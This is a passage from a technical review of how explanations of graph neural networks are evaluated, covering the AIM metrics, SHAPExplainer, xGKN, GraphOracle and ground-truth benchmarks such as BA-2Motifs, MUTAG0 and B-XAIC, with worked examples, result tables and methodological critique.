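| I3: robustness (nodes) | Overlap between explanations before and after a few other nodes get new features |
| I4: robustness (edges) | The same, with a few edges added or removed |
| I5: consistency | Overlap between two explanations of the same graph by the same explainer |
| M1: correctness (nodes) | How much instance-level explanations change when the learned graphs' node features change |
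| M2: correctness (edges) | The same, for the learned graphs' edges |
| M3: redundancy | How far the learned graphs all respond to the same inputs |

Every score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. For a graph $G$, let $h$ be the set of nodes in the explanation, $E$ the correct set and $c$ the predicted class. The learned graphs (filters or projected prototypes) are $H_1,\dots,H_m$, and the correct patterns are $E_1,\dots,E_k$. The accuracy scores are

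$$\mathrm{A1}=\frac{|h\cap E|}{|h\cup E|},\qquad \mathrm{A2}=1-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\min_i\,\mathrm{GED}(H_i,E_j)$$

Suppose an explainer selects atoms 1, 3 and 4 of the four-carbon molecule, and the correct answer is the ring, atoms 1, 2 and 3. The two sets share two atoms and contain four distinct atoms in total, so A1 is 0.5. GED is the graph edit distance, the smallest number of changes that turns one graph into another, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Only the closest learned graph counts for each correct pattern, so a network with 16 filters has more chances to match than one with four, and its useless filters do not worsen its score.

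Sufficiency and necessity are proportions of random subgraphs $S$, where $f(S)$ is the class the network predicts for $S$:

$$\mathrm{I1}=\Pr\big[f(S)=c \,\big|\, h\subseteq S\subseteq G\big],\qquad \mathrm{I2}=\Pr\big[f(S)\neq c \,\big|\, S\subseteq G\setminus h\big]$$

For correctness, the researcher damages the learned graphs inside the trained network and explains every graph in the dataset $D$ again, which gives new explanations $h'$. Redundancy compares the lists $s_i$ of each learned graph's similarity to every input, using Spearman's correlation $\rho$:

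$$\mathrm{M1},\mathrm{M2}=1-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{G\in D}\frac{|h\cap h'|}{|h\cup h'|},\qquad \mathrm{M3}=1-\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j}|\rho(s_i,s_j)|$$

The published formula for M3 seems to contain a slip. It divides by $m(m-1)$, which is twice the number of pairs, so it would give 0.5 to a network whose filters all responded identically, when the natural score would be 0.

### Comparing classes instead of logits

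Proszewska and Siddharth consider drops in logits unreliable for comparing networks, because networks differ in the scale of their outputs and in their decision boundaries. I1 and I2 therefore record only whether the predicted class stays the same. Dividing all of a network's logits by 4, which halved the drop in probability in the sparrow example, would not change either score.

This makes the measure coarser. With two classes, a fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.51 counts as no change, while a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as a complete change. The result also still depends on each network's starting margin. If removing a ring lowers the margin between the two logits by 2 in each of two networks, the prediction changes in a network that started with a margin of 1 but not in one that started with a margin of 4.

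For some correct predictions, no explanation can score well. Suppose the bond-counting network labels a chain of atoms "no ring". Removing atoms from a chain never creates a ring, so the label never changes. Every explanation of this prediction, good or bad, gets 1 for sufficiency and 0 for necessity. A network's average scores therefore depend partly on which class it tends to give to fragments, which can differ between networks for reasons unrelated to their explanations.

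### Keeping part of the surrounding graph

A subgraph cut out of its surroundings is often an out-of-distribution input. For example, the NO₂ group that makes some molecules mutagenic has only two bonds, far fewer than the whole molecules in the training data (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023, *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*).

They also construct a case in which a perfect explanation scores 0. A graph belongs to class 1 if it contains a cycle through all its nodes and has at least a certain number of edges. Nearly every graph in the dataset has enough edges, so the cycle is the right explanation. But the cycle alone has too few edges, so the classifier puts it in the other class. Keeping only the cycle therefore changes the prediction as much as removing it does. The usual combined score is the difference between those two changes, so it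 is 0.

Their solution is to make smaller cuts. In their version of the necessity test, they remove a random tenth of the explanation's edges. In the sufficiency test, they keep the whole explanation and a random nine-tenths of the other edges. If $R$ is the set of removed edges, $K$ the set of other edges kept, and $p$ the probability of the graph's label, the two scores are

$$\mathrm{Fid}_{+}=\mathbb{E}\big[p(G)-p(G\setminus R)\big],\qquad \mathrm{Fid}_{-}=\mathbb{E}\big[p(G)-p(h\cup K)\big]$$

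where $h$ now stands for the explanation's edges. A good explanation has a high $\mathrm{Fid}_{+}$ and a low $\mathrm{Fid}_{-}$. They average each score over 50 random samples.

Zheng and colleagues tested the scores by damaging explanations known to be correct by set amounts, deleting right edges and adding wrong ones. A good score should worsen steadily as the damage increases. For a graph convolutional network on MUTAG, the ordinary necessity score had a correlation of only −0.19 with the damage, while the new one had a perfect −1.00. The new scores were nearly perfect for seven of the eight combinations of network and dataset. In the eighth, a node classification task with GIN, both versions ranked the explanations in the wrong order, possibly because GIN generalised poorly there.

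AIM borrows the idea of sampling but removes much more of each graph. To test sufficiency, it keeps the explanation and keeps each node outside it with probability 0.5. To test necessity, it removes the whole explanation and keeps each remaining node with probability 0.5. Each graph in BA-2motifs, the synthetic dataset of houses and five-node rings, has 25 nodes. If the explanation is exactly the five nodes of the pattern, the sufficiency test uses graphs of about 15 nodes and the necessity test uses graphs of about 10.

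The sufficiency test improves on testing five nodes alone. The necessity test may be worse than the ordinary version, which removes only the explanation and would leave 20 nodes. If the prediction changes, the cause may be the ten other missing nodes. Random sets of the same size, like those Christiansen and colleagues used, would help separate the two effects.

It may be necessary to remove more edges when the measure is the predicted class. If each edge of a five-node ring has a 10 per cent chance of removal, the ring survives intact in 59 per cent of samples, and most networks would probably keep their prediction in many of the others. Zheng and colleagues can detect small effects because they record probabilities, but probabilities are hard to compare across networks.

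Neither version discourages large explanations, a limitation that Zheng and colleagues acknowledge in theirs. Proszewska and Siddharth deliberately leave out sparsity, the usual measure of how small an explanation is, because a small explanation may omit something important. They describe necessity as a check that an explanation includes only critical features, but the formula doesn't test that, because adding an irrelevant node to a necessary explanation usually doesn't lower its score.

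### From filters back to nodes

A kernel network's explanation is a set of filters, so AIM needs another step to get a subgraph of a particular input graph. Proszewska and Siddharth developed SHAPExplainer for this. It uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a result among the players who produced it. An input's Shapley value is the average change it makes to the output over all the orders in which the inputs could be added. SHAP applies Shapley values to models' predictions, and SHAPExplainer uses a fast approximation of SHAP called Deep SHAP.

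In a kernel network, let $S_{ji}$ be the similarity between filter $i$ and the neighbourhood of node $j$, and let $z_i$ be the filter's total over all the nodes. SHAP gives each filter an importance $\phi_i$, so that the importances plus a baseline add up to the logit of the predicted class. SHAPExplainer then divides each filter's importance among the nodes in proportion to their similarities:

$$w_j=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\phi_i\,\frac{S_{ji}}{z_i},\qquad z_i=\sum_{j}S_{ji}$$

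Suppose three nodes have similarities of (2, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 3) to two filters, whose importances are 1.2 and −0.4. For each filter, the similarities sum to 4 across the three nodes.

| Node | Share of filter 1 | Share of filter 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/4 × 1.2 = 0.6 | 0/4 × −0.4 = 0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1/4 × 1.2 = 0.3 | 1/4 × −0.4 = −0.1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1/4 × 1.2 = 0.3 | 3/4 × −0.4 = −0.3 | 0 |

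The node scores add up to 0.8, the same as the filter importances, so the conversion preserves the total. But node 3 scores zero because it counts toward the predicted class through one filter and equally against it through the other. A user who sees only the zero would think the node played no part.

The last steps turn the scores into a set of nodes. A softmax function makes the scores positive and scales them to add up to 1, which gives about 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 here. The method then drops the least important nodes, up to a chosen share of the total. With a share of 0.3, it drops node 3 and keeps the other two.

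The scale of the logits matters again here. If every logit were ten times as large, the node scores would be 6, 2 and 0, and the softmax would give 0.98, 0.02 and 0.002. The same share of 0.3 would then leave only node 1. The two networks make the same predictions and rank the nodes in the same order, but their explanations differ in size.

For ProtGNN, SHAPExplainer finds the part of the input that best matches each prototype and gives that part the prototype's whole importance. A node that appears in several of these parts gets the sum of their importances. This is close to how ProtGNN+ generates its own explanations, but the search for matching parts is slow.

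A kernel network called GKNN was a forerunner of SHAPExplainer. In *Graph Kernel Neural Networks*, Cosmo, Minello and colleagues (2021) trained its filters by trying random edits, such as adding an edge or changing a node's label, and keeping those that seemed likely not to increase the error. The filters are therefore always real graphs with whole edges, and the network can use kernels that don't work with gradient descent. To explain the network, they coloured each node of a molecule by its response to a filter, and ranked each filter by how much the error rose when they set its responses to zero. SHAPExplainer in effect combines the two, weighting the node responses by the importance of the filters.

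### Results on BA-2motifs and MUTAG

Proszewska and Siddharth tested GIN and four other networks. One of them, the graph attention network (GAT), learns how much weight each node should give to each neighbour's message, and some researchers treat these attention weights as a built-in explanation. The table also includes xGKN, Proszewska and Siddharth's revised kernel network.

| Network | Explainer | BA-2motifs A1 | BA-2motifs A2 | MUTAG A1 | MUTAG A2 |
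|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | Integrated Gradients | 0.51 | – | 0.78 | – |
| GAT | Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | – | 0.73 | – |
| ProtGNN | Shapley value sampling | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| GKNN | SHAPExplainer | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| KerGNN | SHAPExplainer | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| xGKN | SHAPExplainer | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

GIN, an ordinary network with a post-hoc explainer, did about as well on A1 as the best kernel networks. Proszewska and Siddharth reasonably conclude that adding interpretable components to a network doesn't guarantee good explanations.

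On BA-2motifs, an explainer that always named all 25 nodes would include the five correct ones and score 5/25 = 0.20. GAT's 0.26 is hardly better than that baseline, and its attention weights, used directly as an explanation, scored exactly 0.20. A score of 0.50 is clearly better, but an explainer could get it by naming the five correct nodes and five wrong ones.

The scores on MUTAG are higher and closer together, and without a similar baseline it's hard to know how much of them to credit to the explainers. The networks also differ in predictive accuracy, though the results vary a lot between splits of the data. ProtGNN was the most accurate, at 89.4 per cent, and had the lowest A1, while GKNN was the least accurate, at 75.7 per cent, and shared the highest A1 with xGKN.

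ProtGNN did better than the kernel networks on sufficiency and necessity but worse on robustness. Proszewska and Siddharth attribute its instability to how it samples subgraphs. The explainer they used for ProtGNN also samples randomly, so it may cause some of the instability. The kernel networks and ProtGNN both had low consistency, especially on real data.

### Altering the filters hardly changes the explanations

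The correctness scores were more surprising, because the instance-level explanations hardly changed even when the learned graphs were severely damaged. Each node had a 50 per cent chance of getting random features (M1), and each pair of nodes had a 50 per cent chance of gaining or losing an edge (M2). Proszewska and Siddharth suggest that the networks may not be using the learned graphs as effectively as intended, which would undermine the main argument for building them in.

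Another possible cause is that SHAPExplainer uses only each atom's share of the total similarity. With the one-edge filter, the four atoms of the example molecule had similarities of 18, 18, 24 and 8. If damage turned that filter into a triangle, the same kernel would give 45, 45, 60 and 18. The shares would barely move: 26, 26, 35 and 12 per cent with the edge, and 27, 27, 36 and 11 per cent with the triangle. But the total that reaches the classifier would rise from 68 to 168, which could easily change the prediction. The network may therefore depend heavily on the filter even though the explanation barely changes.

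This applies mainly to graphs without informative node features, such as the synthetic ones, where the random-walk kernel does little more than count walks. Redundancy among the filters could have a similar effect, and Proszewska and Siddharth found a lot of it. If all the filters respond to the same nodes, altering some of them won't change the explanation much.

Large explanations also overlap by chance. Two explanations that each contain a random 80 per cent of a large graph's nodes have an overlap of about 0.67, so an explainer that includes most of the graph will look insensitive to almost any change. A more direct test would be to damage the filters and record how often the prediction changes.

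### xGKN

Proszewska and Siddharth used these results to redesign KerGNN as xGKN. Its kernel counts only the walks that start at the node in question, so the similarity describes that node and not its whole neighbourhood. For atom 1 and the one-edge filter, this lowers the score from 18 to 6, which is the sum of two starting pairs and four pairs of walks of length 1.

xGKN normalises the node features to make responses to different filters more comparable. It calculates the negative entropy of each filter's responses over the nodes, which depends on how the responses are spread, instead of adding them up. The classifier that follows is as simple as the task allows, often a single linear layer, to keep the link between filters and predictions easy to follow.

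xGKN improved on KerGNN without lowering predictive accuracy. A1 rose from 0.33 to 0.50 on BA-2motifs and from 0.10 to 0.31 on BAMultiShapes, a harder synthetic dataset. Proszewska and Siddharth also report better necessity and a closer link between filters and instance-level explanations. But they designed xGKN in response to AIM and then tested it with the same measures on the same datasets, so results on new data would be more convincing.

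The choice of explainer also matters more for xGKN than for any other network tested. On BA-2motifs, three general-purpose explainers scored between 0.10 and 0.16 on xGKN, worse than naming every node, while SHAPExplainer scored 0.50. The other three may not work well on this design. Or SHAPExplainer may show where the filters respond most strongly, which happens to be the house or the ring, without showing what the classifier does with those responses. A1 can't distinguish these possibilities because it compares the explanation with the correct pattern, not with the network's computation.

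### Choosing the explainer and the threshold by the score

Proszewska and Siddharth chose an explainer for each network mainly by its A1 on BA-2motifs and MUTAG, and preferred the faster one when scores were close. They then included A1 on those same datasets in their results. GIN scored 0.51 with Integrated Gradients, equal to GKNN. With GNNExplainer, it would have scored about 0.25, half of GKNN's score. Each row of the table therefore describes a network together with an explainer that suits it.

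They also chose the threshold (the share of importance to discard) by its A1 where they knew the correct explanation. Elsewhere they chose the threshold that maximised the sum of I1 and I2. Both scores tend to rise as an explanation grows, so this favours large explanations.

They tested the effect of moving the threshold up or down by 0.1 for KerGNN and xGKN, and report that a t-test found no significant differences, which is hard to reconcile with their figures. On BA-2motifs, raising the threshold lowered xGKN's A1 from 0.503 to 0.379. Using the standard deviations they give for ten splits of the data, the t-statistic is about 3.2, well above the usual cut-off of 2.1. The scores on MUTAG were much more stable.

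For ProtGNN, Proszewska and Siddharth chose Shapley value sampling, which took 3.60 seconds on BA-2motifs, over SHAPExplainer, which took 47.44 seconds. SHAPExplainer would have used the parts of the input that match the prototypes. Shapley value sampling is a general post-hoc method that estimates each input's Shapley value from random orderings, without using the prototypes. ProtGNN's scores from I1 to I5 therefore measure how well a standard sampler explains the network, not the quality of the explanation that AIM was supposed to test.

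This made little difference to A1, because SHAPExplainer scored almost the same on ProtGNN (0.33 and 0.64). Its effect on robustness and consistency is unknown. GNNExplainer would have changed the ranking on MUTAG, where its score of 0.76 on ProtGNN matched KerGNN's. However, it scored only 0.18 on BA-2motifs. No single explainer was best for ProtGNN on both datasets.

SHAPExplainer uses the built-in filters but doesn't change the network it explains, so it too is a post-hoc method. The instance-level half of AIM therefore compares post-hoc explanations of different networks. The built-in explanations appear directly only in A2 and M3. M1 and M2 measure them through whichever explainer the researcher chooses.

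GIN and GAT have no learned graphs, so they have no scores for A2 or M1 to M3. Leaving the scores blank is better than entering zeros, as Hesse and colleagues did for LIME, but it means AIM can't show whether a kernel network's filters are more useful than a post-hoc description of GIN. A method such as XGNN could supply graphs for A2 but not for M1 to M3, because its graphs aren't part of GIN. Nobody could damage them inside the network or record how GIN compares them with an input.

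### Masking prototypes inside the model

Liu, Ma and colleagues tested model-level explanations without converting anything into nodes in *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies*, published in August 2025. They tested the learned graphs where the network uses them and recorded the effect on the prediction.

Their own model, GraphOracle, collects small subgraphs from the training data by random walks. For each new graph, it computes a list of dependencies, one per subgraph, from the distance between their embeddings:

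$$\psi(G,S_j)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z_G-z_{S_j}\rVert^2}{2\theta^2}\right)$$

An identical embedding gives 1 and a distant one gives nearly 0. The remaining layers predict the class from this list, much as ProtGNN predicts from its similarities to prototypes. A researcher can therefore delete entries from the list and leave the molecule whole. Liu and colleagues deleted the entries for the subgraphs or prototypes whose importance differed most between classes and measured the drop in the probability of the correct class. They then kept only those entries and measured the drop again. These are the results on MUTAG for the top quarter of the entries:

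| Model | Drop when deleted (points) | Drop when only these are kept (points) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphOracle | 32.4 | 0.2 | 91.0 |
| ProtGNN | 1.4 | 5.0 | 78.0 |
| PGIB | 0.3 | 21.5 | 75.0 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the prototypes of ProtGNN and PGIB don't explain a whole class. For ProtGNN, this agrees with AIM's finding that altering the learned graphs has little effect, and the evidence is more direct because it concerns predictions. On the larger set of 4,337 molecules, deleting half of ProtGNN's prototypes lowered the probability by only 0.01 points.

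The size of GraphOracle's lead is less certain. The measure uses probabilities from different networks, which AIM was designed to avoid. Liu and colleagues also searched widely for good GraphOracle settings but mostly kept the published settings for the other two. On BA-2motifs, PGIB was right only 54.0 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing, so its predictions could get little worse whichever prototypes were deleted.

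Deletion can also fail to show that prototypes matter when they duplicate each other. ProtGNN has ten prototypes for two classes, so the top quarter is only two or three, and similar ones may compensate when these are removed. PGIB combines its prototypes with an embedding of the key subgraph in the input, so its predictions can stay the same without the prototypes. That is a fair objection to presenting the prototypes as the reasons for its predictions, but it doesn't apply to the key subgraph, which is PGIB's instance-level explanation.

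Liu and colleagues also wanted to include XGNN and GLGExplainer, which describe classes for an already trained network, but found it hard to apply the same measures to them. These methods have no list of dependencies to delete from. The alternative is to find each pattern in every input graph and remove it, but finding one graph inside another is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. The researchers compared pictures of the explanations instead. On MUTAG, only GraphOracle's top subgraphs linked NO₂ to the mutagenic class.

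The search is manageable for graphs this small. Molecules in MUTAG have about 18 atoms, and the XGNN patterns had at most five. A computer can quickly check the roughly one million ways to place five labelled nodes among 18. A more serious difficulty is that XGNN generates its patterns, so a pattern may not occur in any real molecule, which would leave nothing to remove. AIM's A2 avoids this problem because it requires only the pattern and a known correct answer. It could at least score both methods on BA-2motifs.

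## Does a known correct answer make the comparison fair?

AIM's accuracy scores are calculated by comparing each explanation with a correct one, which researchers usually get by making the data themselves. They plant a small pattern, called a motif, in each graph and label the graph according to its motif. The motif is then the ground-truth explanation. This seems like a good way to compare different kinds of explainers, because the correct answer is the same whichever network made the prediction.

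Each graph in BA-2Motifs starts as a random tree of 20 nodes, a few of which have many neighbours. One edge then connects the tree to either a five-node ring or a six-edge house (a square with a triangular roof).

*Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2022) introduced a chemical counterpart, MUTAG₀. A carbon ring with an NO₂ group attached, about nine bonds in all, is the only pattern that separates its two classes of molecules.

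### L2xGNN against five post-hoc methods

Serra and Niepert used both datasets to compare L2xGNN's built-in explanations with post-hoc explanations of an ordinary GIN. They trained new networks for each of five data splits. The post-hoc methods were GNNExplainer, PGExplainer, SubgraphX, a version of Grad-CAM for graphs, and GNN-LRP, which traces the output score back through the network along walks.

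Precision is the share of the marked edges that belong to the motif, and recall is the share of the motif's edges that the explainer marked. F1 combines the two as 2PR/(P + R). These are the results in per cent, with standard deviations for F1:

| Explainer | BA-2Motifs precision | BA-2Motifs recall | BA-2Motifs F1 | MUTAG₀ precision | MUTAG₀ recall | MUTAG₀ F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2xGNN, connected | 49.5 | 90.2 | 63.8 ± 1.0 | 65.6 | 82.8 | 70.7 ± 4.3 |
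| L2xGNN, not necessarily connected | 52.1 | 94.7 | 67.1 ± 2.0 | 62.4 | 78.1 | 66.9 ± 3.5 |
| SubgraphX | 54.0 | 74.2 | 60.4 ± 14.2 | 76.1 | 47.6 | 56.8 ± 3.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 50.1 | 72.4 | 59.0 ± 19.0 | 85.6 | 60.8 | 68.8 ± 2.2 |
| GNN-LRP | 34.3 | 36.4 | 33.0 ± 15.7 | 78.6 | 43.5 | 53.4 ± 17.1 |
| GNNExplainer | 22.7 | 62.9 | 32.9 ± 1.0 | 42.2 | 69.2 | 50.2 ± 2.1 |
| PGExplainer | 17.5 | 66.6 | 27.7 ± 9.4 | 57.3 | 54.7 | 54.9 ± 12.0 |

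L2xGNN has the highest F1 on both datasets, but its leads over the best post-hoc method are small compared with the spread across the five splits. If the splits count as independent samples, the t-statistic for each lead is about 1, well short of significance. Post-hoc methods had the best precision and accuracy (the share of all edges sorted correctly). SubgraphX was highest on both measures for BA-2Motifs, with 81.5 per cent accuracy, and Grad-CAM was highest on both for MUTAG₀, with 78.0 per cent accuracy.

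Accuracy means little on BA-2Motifs. Each graph has 25 or 26 edges, and only five or six belong to the motif, so an explainer that marked no edges would be about 78 per cent accurate. The connected version of L2xGNN scored 78.0. For F1, a simple baseline is to mark every edge, which would score about 35, higher than GNNExplainer, PGExplainer or GNN-LRP.

L2xGNN's precision and recall imply that it marked about ten edges per graph. Even the best choice of ten edges would have an F1 of only about 71, so L2xGNN's 67.1 is close to the maximum. Its low precision on BA-2Motifs therefore comes mostly from how many edges it marks rather than which ones.

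The small spread on BA-2Motifs is a more convincing advantage than the average, because the user can expect similar quality each time. But some of the post-hoc methods' spread may come from the networks they explained. Each split produced a new GIN, and if those GINs learned different rules, a faithful explainer should have given different explanations.

### When a faithful explanation gets a low score

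Counting edges would work on BA-2Motifs, just as counting bonds let the network recognise rings. Every graph has 25 nodes, but a graph with a house has 26 edges and a graph with a ring has 25, so a network that answers "house" whenever it counts 26 edges is always right.

Removing any one edge from a house graph would change this network's answer, so a faithful explanation has to give all 26 edges the same importance. Only six of them belong to the house, so the explanation has a precision of 23 per cent (6/26), a recall of 100 per cent and an F1 of 37.5 per cent. An explanation that marked only the house's edges would have an F1 of 100 per cent, even though those edges matter no more to this network than the others.

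Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, seem to have found a real case. They trained three kinds of graph network on BA-2Motifs, and all three classified every graph correctly. They then explained the networks with Integrated Gradients and scored the explanations with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct node ranks above a randomly chosen incorrect one. A random explanation scores about 0.5.

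When the planted motif was treated as the correct answer, Integrated Gradients scored 1.0 on GIN but 0.776 on a graph echo state network, which leaves most of its weights at their random starting values. Fontanesi and colleagues noticed that the average number of neighbours per node is 2 in every ring graph and 2.08 in every house graph. So they tried a different correct answer, the nodes with more than three neighbours, which raise the average. Integrated Gradients then scored 1.0 on the echo state network and 0.412 on GIN.

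This argument is partly circular, because Fontanesi and colleagues used explanations to work out which rule each network had learned, then used that rule to judge the explanations. The results for the third network, GC, show why this is risky. They believe GC learned the planted rule, but on BA-2Motifs its explanations matched the alternative answer better (0.958 compared with 0.893). Still, a second post-hoc method showed the same change for the echo state network, from 0.769 to 1.0.

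The shortcut could also favour L2xGNN. If its second network receives about ten edges from either type of graph, it can't use the total number of edges, while an ordinary GIN can. L2xGNN may match the motif more often because it is more likely to have learned it. That would be a good reason to use L2xGNN, but it wouldn't show that its explanations are more faithful than a post-hoc explanation of GIN. But Fontanesi and colleagues' GIN does seem to have learned the motif, so the shortcut may not explain much of the gap.

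A network can also use only part of a motif. In a related dataset where the task is to classify nodes, *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found that the square or the triangle alone predicted the label nearly as well as the whole house. In BA-2Motifs, only house graphs contain a triangle, so a network could ignore the rest of the house. An explanation that marked only the triangle's three edges would then be exactly right, but its recall would be 50 per cent and its F1 66.7, almost the same as L2xGNN's 67.1.

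The paper's remedy is to search for the most compact pattern that reliably leads a particular trained network to the right class and use that as the correct answer. This should help when comparing several explainers of one network. If the networks differ, each may need its own correct answer, which would leave no common standard for the comparison.

Some networks learn only one of the classes. *DT+GNN* (2022) introduces a graph network built from decision trees, whose rules people can read. When trained to distinguish graphs containing houses from graphs containing rings, it learned to detect houses and classified everything else as "not a house". Its explanations for house graphs matched the house, but its explanations for ring graphs did not match the ring, because the network did not use the ring to classify them.

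Serra and Niepert used such a mismatch to diagnose a model. A graph convolutional network with L2xGNN classified only 67 per cent of BA-2Motifs graphs correctly, and the explanations suggested that most of its correct predictions depended on the ring. They concluded that the network had failed to learn the intended patterns, and they recommended using such explanations to find faults in models. This is a sensible use, but the same mismatch would have counted against the explainer in their accuracy test.

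Comparing explanations with a planted answer can also lead to the opposite error, rewarding a method that misses a network's bias. In *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment*, Zhao and colleagues (2023) deliberately trained a biased network on graphs in which the type of base graph was linked to the type of motif. A good explanation should have exposed the bias. PGExplainer instead produced much the same explanations as for an unbiased network, and they still agreed closely with the planted motifs, so they would have scored well.

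### Five pitfalls

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, had already warned about these problems. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, lists their five pitfalls:

- **Bias term:** the network predicts a class by default, using a constant, so no part of the input is responsible.
- **Redundant evidence:** the input contains more evidence than the network needs, and it uses only some of it.
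- **Trivial explanation:** a simple rule finds the correct answer without examining the network.
- **Weak model:** the network hasn't learned the task well, so its reasons differ from the correct ones.
- **Misaligned architecture:** the network's design leads it to use the input in a way that doesn't fit the planted answer.

The rings that DT+GNN treats as "not houses" are close to the bias-term case, and the triangle is redundant evidence. Either could lower every explainer's score on one network without changing which explainer is best, but they could determine the result of a comparison between networks.

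Faber and colleagues built three benchmarks, called infection, community and saturation. Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks*, wrote a program that generates datasets designed to avoid the pitfalls. The eight explainers they tested failed on graphs where the correct explanation was large. *GInX-Eval* (2023) tests the planted answer as if it were another explainer, alongside random edges and the reverse of the planted answer. This is a useful precaution, because a planted answer that did badly would be a poor standard for judging explainers.

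Planted answers have some use for ordinary networks. Tan and colleagues scored explainers on three datasets, including MUTAG₀, both against planted answers and with a combined measure of necessity and sufficiency, and found that the two sets of scores were strongly correlated. This supports using planted answers to choose between explainers, but it is weaker support for using them to compare an explainer of one network with an explanation built into another.

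### Transparent models as the correct answer

Another way to get a correct answer is to explain a model simple enough for people to read its rules. Those rules are then the correct explanation by definition, even if they include a shortcut. They also describe the same model as the post-hoc explanation.

Researchers have tried this on tabular data, training 35 transparent models on 14 public datasets. The models were decision trees, linear and logistic regressions, and naive Bayes classifiers, which combine the evidence from each feature as if the features were independent. For a decision tree, the correct answer was the set of features on the path that led to the prediction. For a regression, it was the features with the largest coefficients. The researchers explained individual predictions with four post-hoc methods, including LIME and SHAP.

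The features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest usually mattered to the model, but both methods missed many others that mattered, and neither ranked the features well overall. No method was best for every type of model. SHAP did very well on decision trees, while LIME did better on regressions. LIME did badly on naive Bayes, probably because it approximates the model with a linear formula and naive Bayes isn't linear.

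SHAP's poor results on regressions depend on how the researchers defined the correct answer. Suppose a model computes 3a + b, and in one row a is 0.1 above its average and b is 2 above its own. Going by the coefficients, a is more important. SHAP multiplies each coefficient by the variable's distance from its average, which gives 0.3 for a and 2 for b, so it ranks b first.

Both rankings are valid. The coefficients describe the model and are the same for every row, while SHAP describes what moved this prediction away from the average. The test judged an explanation of one prediction against a description of the whole model. Knowing exactly how a model works therefore doesn't settle what the correct explanation is. The results may also not carry over to neural networks, which are much more complicated than these models.

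Kuk, Bobek and Nalepa (2022), in *Comparing explanations from glass-box and black-box machine-learning models*, used the datasets' labels as the correct answer. They explained several opaque classifiers with methods that produce if-then rules, then used those rules to classify new cases. A decision tree did better than the extracted rules on three fairly simple datasets. Rules from a method called Anchor did slightly better than the tree on two others and much better at predicting who survived the Titanic.

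This test can include both kinds of explanation, but it measures how well the rules predict the correct answers, so a rule that faithfully reproduced a classifier's mistakes would lose points. Kuk and colleagues also reported only the best result for each rule method on each dataset. Anchor's result was therefore the best across several classifiers, while the decision tree had only one result to report.

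### ProtoPNet as the correct answer

In *Evaluating Post-hoc Interpretability with Intrinsic Interpretability*, Amorim, Abreu and colleagues (2023) proposed using ProtoPNet's explanations as the correct answer for images. They trained three ordinary image networks and, separately, three ProtoPNets with the same backbones to classify lymph-node tissue as benign or malignant, using a dataset of 327,680 small images.

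They then applied eight post-hoc methods to the ordinary networks and compared each attribution map with ProtoPNet's similarity maps for the same image. They used four prototypes per network and ranked the methods on each of ten similarity measures.

SmoothGrad and Occlusion agreed most with ProtoPNet overall. SmoothGrad averages the gradients for several noisy copies of an image, and Occlusion covers one region at a time. LIME and Deconvolution, which passes a signal backwards through the network, agreed least. But the order depended on the backbone. With DenseNet121 and the first prototype, SmoothGrad had an average rank of 2.2 and Deconvolution 6.2, where 1 is best. With ResNet152, Deconvolution was ahead, with 3.6 to SmoothGrad's 5.0.

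Amorim and colleagues justify their choice of reference by saying that people consider built-in explanations more faithful to the model. A fair comparison should test that belief, but they assume it, which gives ProtoPNet a perfect score before the experiment starts. Any disagreement with ProtoPNet lowers a post-hoc method's score, even where the post-hoc method is right. Chaszczewicz describes the same objection from an earlier debate about language models, that scoring one method by its agreement with another assumes the other is nearly ideal.

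The assumption is doubtful for ProtoPNet in particular, since Xu-Darme and colleagues found that its visualisations often point to the wrong regions. Even a perfect account of ProtoPNet would not explain the ordinary network that the post-hoc methods were applied to. Amorim and colleagues take the paired networks' agreement on 95 to 97 per cent of the test images as a sign that the models are related, but two networks can make the same predictions for different reasons.

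The ranking may partly measure how smooth each method's maps are. ProtoPNet's maps have a low resolution and look smooth when enlarged, and Amorim and colleagues suggest that this may be why the smoother post-hoc maps matched them better. Running the eight methods on ProtoPNet would at least remove the difference between the models. If a post-hoc explanation then disagreed with ProtoPNet's own, one of the two would be incomplete or wrong, but the comparison would not show which.

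### Known answers for real molecules

Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025), in *B-XAIC Dataset*, return to planted answers but try to check that the network uses them. They labelled 50,000 real molecules with explicit rules for seven tasks. The tasks are to detect boron, phosphorus, a halogen atom, an indole (a double ring containing one nitrogen), patterns known to cause false alarms in drug screening, more than four rings, and a ring of more than six atoms.

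The benchmark also handles the bias-term pitfall. If a molecule has no boron, no atom is responsible for the answer "no boron", so a good explanation should give all the atoms similar importance. An explainer gets 1 for such a molecule if none of its importance values is an outlier and 0 otherwise. Where the pattern is present, the score is AUROC. These are some of the averages for GIN:

| Explainer | Pattern absent | Pattern present |
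|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.39 | 0.85 |
| Deconvolution | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| PGMExplainer | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| SubgraphX | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.68 | 0.67 |

The gradient-based methods were good at finding a pattern but often highlighted something when there was none. A benchmark with a motif in every graph, such as BA-2Motifs, can't reveal this error.

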